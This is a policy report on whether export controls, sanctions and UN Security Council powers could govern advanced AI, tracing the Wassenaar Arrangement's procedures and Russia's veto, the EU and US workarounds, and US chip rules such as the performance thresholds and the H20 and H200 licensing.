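# Sanctions, export controls and the UN system as models for governing advanced AI

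## Export controls, sanctions and UN powers: what they are and what they would have to control in AI

Export controls and sanctions are the two main legal tools governments use to try to keep dangerous technology away from other states and groups. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can leave a country or reach foreigners. Sanctions restrict the trade, finance or travel of a named state, company or person to change, limit or condemn its conduct. Both are mostly national law, but the United Nations Security Council can order all member states to restrict the same trade. Governments built these tools to control items such as reactor parts, missile components and chemicals. Since October 2022 the United States has also used export controls to keep the chips that train advanced AI out of China.

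### Dual-use technology

Most items that need a licence are dual-use technology rather than weapons. Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. The usual nuclear example is the triggered spark gap, an electrical switch about the size of a soup can. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves, but the FBI's *From Spies and Terrorists* (2007) explains that it can also detonate a nuclear bomb. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, an entry on the UN's disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, gives the chemical example of thiodiglycol, which is used in pen ink and is also a precursor of mustard agents.

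A flat ban on either item would mostly hurt hospitals and pen makers, so the law restricts them according to purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws such weapons, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, the treaty's watchdog, sets out this rule. Licensing applies much the same idea to trade. Before the goods leave, an official asks who is buying, how much, and what for.

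### Export controls, sanctions and the chip rules in between

The European Union's dual-use regulation is a typical export control. An annex lists the controlled items, from nuclear materials to electronics and computers, and a company that wants to sell one abroad applies to its national authority for a licence. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the applicant must state the end user, the country of destination and the end use, and keep records for five years. Because no list is ever complete, an unlisted item can also need a licence if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Lawyers call this an end-use control.

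SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions by target and aim. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve international security and non-proliferation (preventing the spread of weapons). Trade sanctions apply to one state or end user and seek a specific change in behaviour, so, at least on paper, they end when the target changes its conduct. A licence requirement for spark gaps has no such end condition, because it was not imposed in response to anyone's conduct.

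The American chip controls on China fit neither description well. Kevin Wolf's February 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, lists how the October 2022 rule differed from most earlier export controls. The United States imposed it alone, against one country, for strategic goals concerning what the Chinese economy would be able to do. The rule also covered goods and services far removed from any weapon: the advanced computers that help to design military equipment, the chips inside those computers, the machines that make the chips, the parts of those machines, and even Americans' help in repairing the machines.

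Some of the stated reasons for the rule were traditional, such as China's weapons programmes. But the Biden administration also treated China's ability to make such things domestically as a threat in itself, which makes the rule unusual both as an export control and as a sanction. Like a sanction, it has a single target, but China could get it lifted only by giving up that ability.

The line between export controls and sanctions has since blurred further. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, which brings them closer to sanctions. China has used its own controls on critical minerals in a similar way, first in response to American restrictions and later against Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. The US Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence,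 grew from under 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 in March 2025, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. Listing targets by name is a sanctions technique, even when it is done under export control law. Wolf points out that most American allies, including those in Europe, had to fit their 2022 export controls on Russia into their sanctions laws, because they generally had no legal power to impose export controls outside the agreed international lists.

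A proposal to "put export controls on AI" can mean keeping a dangerous capability from anyone likely to misuse it, or it can mean keeping one country behind. Many governments might join an effort to do the first, but joining the second would mean taking a side in someone else's rivalry. SIPRI worries that the more states use export controls for such rivalries, the more they will erode the legitimacy of shared non-proliferation controls.

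### Who can agree on controls, and who can impose them

Shared export controls are based on four multilateral regimes. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree by consensus on control lists, the technical lists of items that need an export licence.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use items that could help a bomb programme. It has 48 participating governments. Some official sources date it to 1992, the year in which it adopted its dual-use guidelines.
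- The Australia Group (1985) covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could go into chemical or biological weapons. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran prompted it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* gives its membership as 42 countries.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, with related dual-use items. It has 35 members.
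- The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technologies. Its 42 states have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there, so it is the regime nearest to AI.

None of the four regimes can compel a government to do anything. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding. It takes no collective decisions on licences, and each participant applies the guidelines through its own national law. Because the regimes decide by consensus, one member can block a new entry, as Russia has been doing in the Wassenaar Arrangement. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

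The UN Security Council can go further. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", and no other body has Charter authority to bind all of them, as Mishra (2026) noted in *UN chief warns ‘law of the jungle’ is replacing rule of law*. Under Chapter VII, once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it may order measures short of armed force. Article 41 lists these as including a complete or partial break in economic relations and in postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". The drafters were thinking of cables and wireless, but on a plain reading the words also cover a network connection to a data centre. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block it.

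Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Except on internal matters such as the UN budget, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, which the United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) describes as non-binding. This is true even when a veto has blocked the Security Council from acting. A 1950 resolution, "Uniting for peace", lets the Assembly take up the matter at once, but according to United Nations guidance on the *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, it can then only recommend collective measures. The Council and the Assembly both deal mainly with states. If either wants a company to do something, a government normally has to pass or apply a law that covers the company.

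### The AI supply chain: objects, files and services

A long chain of companies produces an AI model, and what a government would have to control changes along that chain. At some stages it is a physical object that a customs officer can hold, and at others it is a file or a service sold over a network.

Chip-making equipment is the clearest case of an object. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to project patterns onto silicon. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows a single supplier of these machines, ASML of the Netherlands. Other essential machines come from American companies such as Applied Materials, and from Japan. The sellers are private, but there are few of them and they are in allied countries. The machines also need maintenance, so a government that has lost control of a machine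 may still have some control over its servicing.

The next stage is the chip's design, which is a file. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them largely for their own data centres. The designers depend on specialised software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. A designer owns the file and sends it to another company to make the chip, so a control at this stage has to restrict either the transfer of design software to foreign engineers or the transfer of finished designs to foreign factories.

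A factory then turns the design file into a physical chip. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the advanced silicon for all four of these designers. MacroPolo puts TSMC's share of all advanced chips at 90%. An AI chip may therefore have an American design but be made in Taiwan on a Dutch machine, so the United States would miss a good part of the trade if it watched only its own ports. Chips are also small, valuable and numerous, which makes them much harder to track than lithography machines.

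The security risk from chips depends on how many a buyer accumulates and how it uses them, so a single chip poses little threat and a licence for one shipment captures the risk poorly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* (2024) observed that several American universities held between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's then most sought-after chips for ordinary research, while developers trained advanced models on clusters of thousands. The Centre would have preferred to monitor chips remotely after sale, but it conceded that the hardware of the time had no mechanism for this and that traditional export controls might be the only option for a while.

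Accumulation happens in data centres. The building and its chips stay where they are, but the owner rents out their computing power by the hour or for a fixed term, and customers may be in other countries. The large cloud providers in Globaïa's map of the chain are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, all private companies. From this point in the chain on, the hardware's owner and user may be different parties under different governments.

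Training is harder to classify because it is an activity. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or China's Alibaba, runs data through a learning algorithm on a large cluster to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. A foreign developer can train a model by renting the cluster over a network, without any chips crossing a border.

Those adjusted numbers are the model weights, which SIPRI describes as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model". They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Existing EU rules count software and technology as dual-use items and treat anyone who transmits such an item electronically as an exporter. However, the Centre for Future Generations notes that both the EU rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement exclude software that is generally available to the public. When a company releases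 an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, there seems to be nothing left to license. Controlling exports by their intended purpose is also harder than it was with thiodiglycol, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that even its developer cannot test for all of them.

Most users have only remote access to a model. They send a request over a network and receive an answer, while the weights and the chips stay with the provider. Classical export controls apply when an item leaves the country, and here no item leaves. But the provider keeps more control than a seller of spark gaps ever had, since it can refuse a customer, monitor what the customer does, or cut off access at any time. Sanctions can forbid dealings with a named party whatever the goods or services, so at first sight they seem the better match for this stage.

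Private companies own nearly every stage of the AI supply chain. The Bank for International Settlements finds that American firms such as Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and Chinese ones such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are present across most or all of the chain, while TSMC and ASML specialise. China also has a parallel chain, with Huawei's HiSilicon in design, SMIC in fabrication, and Naura and AMEC in equipment. Wolf recalls that when governments built the present control system in the 1990s, the critical technology for advanced weapons was more likely to come from defence contractors. Now it often comes from companies that sell mainly to civilians and understand their products far better than any licensing office does.

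Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds a dual-use item to its list, its members ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether anyone can control it, and whether trying to do so would be worthwhile, given the number of suppliers and the size of the civilian market. A lithography machine with only one maker passes this test easily, but a model file that anyone can download almost certainly fails it. The test was not designed for rented computing clusters or chatbot accounts. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of export controls, sanctions and Security Council resolutions fit each stage of the AI supply chain than whether these tools work for AI as a whole.

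## How supplier states agree on what to control

An internationally agreed export control on AI chips or models would most likely begin as an entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. The process of adding and changing entries is easiest to follow for a mundane item such as the industrial laser.

### From proposal to licence

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member government proposes a change to the control list. Specialists from the member states negotiate the wording in the Experts Group, and the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held in Vienna each December, then decides. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes both bodies. The founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires consensus for every decision.

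The specialists assess an item much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, asking, among other things, whether buyers could get it outside the member states, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a Malaysian newspaper reprint of a Hong Kong report. They also have to define the item. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) lists the ability to do this as one of three assumptions behind all international technology controls. The other two are that governments know whom to aim the controls at and can control transfers across borders.

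The Wassenaar Arrangement's members updated the laser entries at their plenary on 3–4 December 2025. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) notes that the car, shipbuilding and aerospace industries often use such lasers. One common type, which emits a continuous near-infrared beam, had generally needed a licence above 1 kilowatt of output. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the threshold is now 2 kilowatts.

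The decision in Vienna did not immediately change the rules for European laser makers. The European Commission adopted the new figures on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The rule took effect on 20 November, almost a year after the plenary. Norway, which is outside the EU, then incorporates the EU list into its own regulations.

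The exporter's own government decides on each licence, and its refusal does not bind other governments. If a government refuses a sale to a non-member of an item on the list's sensitive tier, it must tell the other members within 60 days. Another member that approves essentially the same sale within three years must report that too. Listed items can still be exported under licence. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods the Union sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

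### Thresholds and why they age

List entries use numerical thresholds wherever possible. According to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres falls into the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and members should approve its export only on "rare occasions". An engineer at the exporting company and a licensing officer can therefore read the same data sheet and reach the same answer without guessing at anyone's intentions.

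But a control threshold can become outdated as technology improves. A laser power that once suggested an unusual customer may now be common in car plants. The EU list of November 2026 also raised the energy density above which a rechargeable battery cell needs a licence, from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. It removed underwater vision and lighting systems because the Wassenaar members no longer considered them militarily significant.

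Progress can also make an old threshold too lax. The Australia Group used to control automated machines that build DNA only if they could make continuous chains longer than 1,500 bases. It has lowered the threshold to 500, presumably because a buyer can join shorter pieces together.

AI hardware has both problems. With each new generation of chips, more ordinary products exceed a fixed threshold, while a buyer who wants a lot of computing power can combine chips that fall below it. Taking a year to turn an agreed threshold into law is tolerable for lasers and batteries, but it looks slow for AI chips.

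### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, preceded Wassenaar and gave its members much more power over one another. Western states set it up in 1949, without a treaty, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members and a staff of about 30 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris.

CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that exports of the most sensitive items needed the consent of every member. The United States could therefore block a sale to Moscow that Italy supported. Members could also treat target countries differently. They were stricter with China than with the Soviet Union until 1972, then gradually relaxed the rules for China as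 Washington sought Beijing's support against Moscow.

A veto over licences, such as CoCom's, is of little use when officials cannot tell that a company has misdescribed its goods. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. It got them past the authorities by describing them as simpler models.

The members gave up this system because the Cold War had ended. They no longer thought an East-West division was the right basis for controls, and they wanted to include Russia. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar after promising, in Ford's account, not to sell plutonium reprocessing equipment to Iran.

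If the Wassenaar Arrangement had kept CoCom's veto over individual exports, Russia, as a member, would have had a say in every sensitive Western sale. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting that, so each member decides for itself which exports to allow. Under its founding text, the Arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

Wassenaar's lack of a veto soon became a problem for the United States. In April 2000 William Reinsch, then the senior US export control official, told a Senate hearing that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar regarded China as "a market that they will service". In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the listing only required the Dutch government to consider a licence. Under CoCom, an American objection could have blocked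 the sale. This time, as The Star recounts, Washington had to campaign for a refusal. The Dutch did not issue the licence, but Washington had only one supplier to deal with, and it was in a closely allied country.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto each other's exports, as CoCom members could, but they can still veto each other's proposals to change the control lists. This combination is awkward for anyone who wants to control a new technology. NTI writes that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto over list revisions, but that is hard to reconcile with the consensus rule in the founding text or with what has happened since 2022.

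### Two attempts to list software

AI models are software, and governments have twice tried to add contested software to the control list. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, as a munition. CoCom's list controlled encryption too, and Wassenaar inherited the entry. Software companies complained that foreign customers would buy from someone else. Cryptographers and civil-liberties groups objected that source code is a form of speech. To make the point, some of them printed the code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, which the rules did not cover. Volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

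The Wassenaar members based their threshold for encryption products on key length, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In December 1998 they stopped controlling products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market software with keys of up to 64 bits. But earlier that year a civil-liberties group had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Customers therefore needed longer keys, and ordinary browsers and banking programs soon exceeded the limit. In 2000 the members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market software. More specialised encryption products are still on the list, and NTI records further changes to the encryption text in 2009, 2012 and 2023.

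States can put software on control lists, but the controls lasted best for products with few sellers and few buyers. An entry that defined a dangerous AI model by the computing power used to train it would probably become outdated, much as limits based on encryption key length did. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, as they could the encryption program PGP.

The second attempt concerned hacking tools. Western companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and in December 2013 the plenary added controls on "intrusion software" and on systems for monitoring internet traffic. The drafters listed the systems and software that generate, deliver or control intrusion software and, in a separate entry, the technology for developing it. They left out the malicious code itself because listing it would have made anyone travelling abroad with an infected laptop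 an exporter.

The technology entry caused most of the trouble. To fix a flaw in its program, a company usually needs someone to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation looks a lot like technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US licensing agency, proposed adding the controls to American law. Security researchers and companies such as Google protested that they would need licences to warn foreign colleagues about flaws, sometimes within the same firm.

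In March 2016 the US government conceded that the members would have to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A US rule did not take effect until 2022, although the EU had applied the original text since the end of 2014.

The procedure was as much at fault as the wording. Governments negotiate these drafts in confidence, and many of the people who knew how defenders work saw the text only after 41 states had agreed to it. A control on AI systems that find software flaws would face the same objection, because defenders use those systems too. Its drafters would also depend more on companies than the drafters did in 2013, because developers know best what their models can do.

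### Russia's veto and the way round it

Russia belongs to three of the four regimes, all but the Australia Group, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 damaged all three. Russia held the chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime at the time. Brockmann reports that most partners stopped working with the Russian chair on matters such as outreach, while their technical experts kept meeting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a public statement that year. Wassenaar issued one only because its chair does so alone.

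The proposals Russia stopped are not fully known, because the members treat their exchanges as confidential. The best evidence is the controls that other states later adopted on their own. SIPRI lists quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as subjects that the members discussed in Wassenaar and then controlled through national and EU law. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), citing the European Parliament's research service, adds advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing chips, the two items that matter most for AI.

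Russia has an obvious motive to block new items. The EU's Russia sanctions define banned dual-use goods by reference to the EU control list, which normally follows the regimes' lists. Any new item Russia lets through in Vienna can therefore become one it may not buy from Europe.

Some updates still passed, including new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, according to NTI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes across the regimes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. In 2025 the Wassenaar members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and the underwater lights. These are useful maintenance updates, but none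 concerns AI.

The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. No statement of its outcome had appeared by 5 December, and in late November the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 lists as current.

From 2024, a growing number of the other members got round the veto by writing the blocked drafts into their own laws in closely matching terms. The United States did so in September 2024 for quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and metal 3D printers. It also waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the text.

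An EU member state may publish a national control list, and the others may then require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes. Because the mechanism is voluntary, an exporter in one EU country could face a rule that did not exist in a neighbouring one. The Commission wanted all 27 states to apply the same public controls at the same time.

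The EU's solution depended on a close reading of its dual-use regulation, which lets the Commission amend the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. The regulation does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted the item. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted a new list on that basis on 8 September 2025, and it came into force in mid-November.

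The EU's own additions are numbered in a new 500 series. Quantum computers, for example, are entry 4A506 (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission revises dual-use list*, 2025). Other entries cover special electron microscopes, tools for testing chips at very low temperatures, and chips with very high computing performance.

In April 2026 the member states accepted a second set of commitments, and the November 2026 list extended the controls to less powerful data-centre chips and more extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment. The EU also narrowed its own general entry on computer technology, which no longer covers the know-how for developing quantum computers, although the computers themselves remain on the list.

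Countries outside the Union followed closely. The British government laid similar regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, to take effect a month later. Russia's veto has delayed these controls and made them less uniform, but it has not prevented them. Wassenaar members have to report refused licences only for items on the Wassenaar list, so refusals under an EU-only entry need not be reported unless governments make a separate arrangement. States that never copied the draft also remain free to sell the items it covers.

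### A new regime, or China in the old one

Because the drafts now become law outside the regime, some former American officials have asked why the allies should keep negotiating with Russia. In Senate testimony in 2023, Kevin Wolf called for a new regime of close allies alongside the existing four. Ford proposes "sub-regimes" of like-minded states, and controls that depend on the destination country as well as the type of item.

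Ford would keep the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes. He thinks they still work because even bitter rivals gain when no further state acquires such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. But he argues that Wassenaar and the missile regime date from a time when great-power rivalry was fading, and that they do not suit a world in which it has returned.

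SIPRI replies that these proposals have won little support and that the existing regimes still function. Even without a consensus, Wassenaar gave governments a place to discuss controls that they later adopted on their own. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, its review of 2025, found no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments.

The record since 2024 supports SIPRI's view on drafting, but it is much weaker evidence that no new group is needed. The proposals may have stalled because the workaround made them seem less urgent, or because few allies wanted to join controls aimed at China. Wassenaar's usefulness also depends on the experts governments send, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings. Russia also takes part in those meetings, so it hears whatever the allies discuss there.

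The closest thing to a new group on AI so far is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* (2025) classifies it under export licensing, but its stated aim is to secure the supply chain for AI and chips. The states named in the entry do not include Russia or China.

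China is a larger absence from Wassenaar, and sources disagree about whether it ever applied to join. SIPRI writes that China applied in the 2000s and that its application stalled over members' concerns about proliferation. The Star's article cites a diplomatic source in Vienna who said China had never applied. Both accounts agree that China applied to the missile regime, which did not admit it.

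China nevertheless borrows from the Wassenaar list, for instance in its controls on drones. It also quotes the founding text to criticize the United States. Its foreign ministry accuses "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into "a new COCOM".

SIPRI suggests that the members reconsider China's applications. It hopes membership would draw China back towards the agreed lists and away from national controls that go well beyond them, such as those on critical minerals. There is also a technical argument for admitting China. Members are supposed to consider whether buyers can get an item from non-members, and as China produces more advanced technology, buyers will more often be able to, so a list without China would control less and less of what matters.

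Admitting China would give it the same veto that Russia has been using, because the members decide by consensus. The United States and Japan may well refuse for that reason, and one refusal is enough to keep China out. How much the veto would matter depends on the purpose of the control. China could plausibly agree to a control meant to keep a dangerous AI capability from terrorists, and such a control would achieve little without China, which has its own chipmakers and AI developers. But it would never agree to one meant to keep Chinese AI behind, so allies who want that will have to arrange it outside the regime.

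## How US controls on AI chips work, from the shipped chip to rented computing power

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China under American law alone, without waiting for international consensus. It has rewritten the restrictions several times since. A company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad has to work out how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, who ultimately owns the buyer and, since November 2026, who will use the chip over a network. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, officials decide whether to allow the sale.

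### Measuring the chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the formula in words: double the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, then multiply by the bit length. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. With the rate in trillions per second:

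TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 494.75 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the score stays the same and a manufacturer cannot lower it just by quoting a different precision.

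A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and other restricted destinations, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. When the 4,800 threshold was introduced in October 2022, the control covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that BIS had put too much weight on link speed. Manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips with adjustable links, and buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

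Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS replaced the link-speed test in October 2023 with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Without this test, a manufacturer could divide one powerful processor into several small ones, each under 4,800 TPP, and leave the buyer to connect them. BIS also created a "grey zone" of somewhat weaker chips, for which sellers must notify BIS in advance.

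Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below all of these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, but it has very fast memory, which is very important for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China needed a licence. BIS can impose such a requirement by sending a company a private notice called an is-informed letter. Sending a letter is quicker than writing a new formula, but other companies may not learn what the government has decided.

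### The destination, the buyer's owner and the place of manufacture

The October 2022 chip controls mainly targeted China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries elsewhere. The group includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as the countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran.

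Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence, anywhere in the world, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed this reading on 31 May 2026, in guidance that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

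The H100 is made in Taiwan, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. In outline, the rule applies when a foreign factory makes a product directly from specified US technology or software, or on production equipment based on them, and the product is going to a destination or user that the rule covers. *United States Announces Export Controls*, an account of the October 2022 measures, notes that every high-end chip in the world has a direct or indirect connection to the United States.

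The foreign direct product rule now applies to advanced AI chips whatever their destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US jurisdiction continues after a chip's first sale, so BIS also regulates "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. These controls still apply when the chip is mounted in a foreign-made server.

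Between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and car software without the required US licences. The foreign direct product rule applied even though the products were made outside the United States. The sensors were of a kind found in smartphones and cars. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Bosch disclosed the sales itself and agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty.

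### The Entity List

Bosch needed licences for such ordinary parts because Huawei is on the Entity List. A listing can cover goods well below the thresholds for AI chips, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal.

In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a much larger penalty of $252 million. BIS had listed one of its Chinese customers in 2020. Over the next two years the company shipped ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. It had no licence for the sales, which were worth about $126 million. The penalty was twice that amount, the most the law allows.

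The Entity List names organisations one at a time, so a listed company can set up a new subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS made the restrictions apply automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths, and the two governments agreed a one-year truce. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice that extends the suspension. The separate headquarters test for AI chips still applies, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company cannot freely buy H100s, but it may be able to buy many other products that its parent cannot.

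### Licence decisions, and the H20 and H200

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments. For each kind of application, BIS publishes whether officials will presume denial, presume approval, or decide case by case. By changing these policies, the government can open or close a market without changing the control list, as it did for China in 2025 and 2026.

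In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, in return for export licences. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets most of its powers, forbids fees for licence applications.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth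 below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product. According to Baker McKenzie, the certifications also cover remote access, so that an approved buyer cannot rent the chips to someone BIS would have refused. Testing brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff and avoid calling it an export tax.

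The legal route remained open in late November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a limited exception to a presumption of denial that otherwise still applies. Beijing has been less keen than Washington may have expected. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) called China's response to the H200 lukewarm and reported that it was considering its own import restrictions.

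The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China advanced chips it would not otherwise have and creates enforcement problems. The 25% levy also raises a question about the policy's purpose, because it does not make an H200 any less useful for designing weapons. The government must either think the risk acceptable or value the trade more than it fears the risk. Allies that Washington asks to give up their own sales to China will notice this.

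### How the Netherlands and Japan came to control chip-making equipment

Those allies matter most for chip-making machines, because American companies are not the only suppliers. When the October 2022 rule restricted American sales of these machines to China, the manufacturers worried that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take the business. China could also have kept building advanced factories with the competitors' equipment.

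In January 2023 the US, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from July 2023. From September the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines. These are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines, but a skilled factory can make quite advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule named China. In October 2023 BIS brought its own equipment controls closer to theirs.

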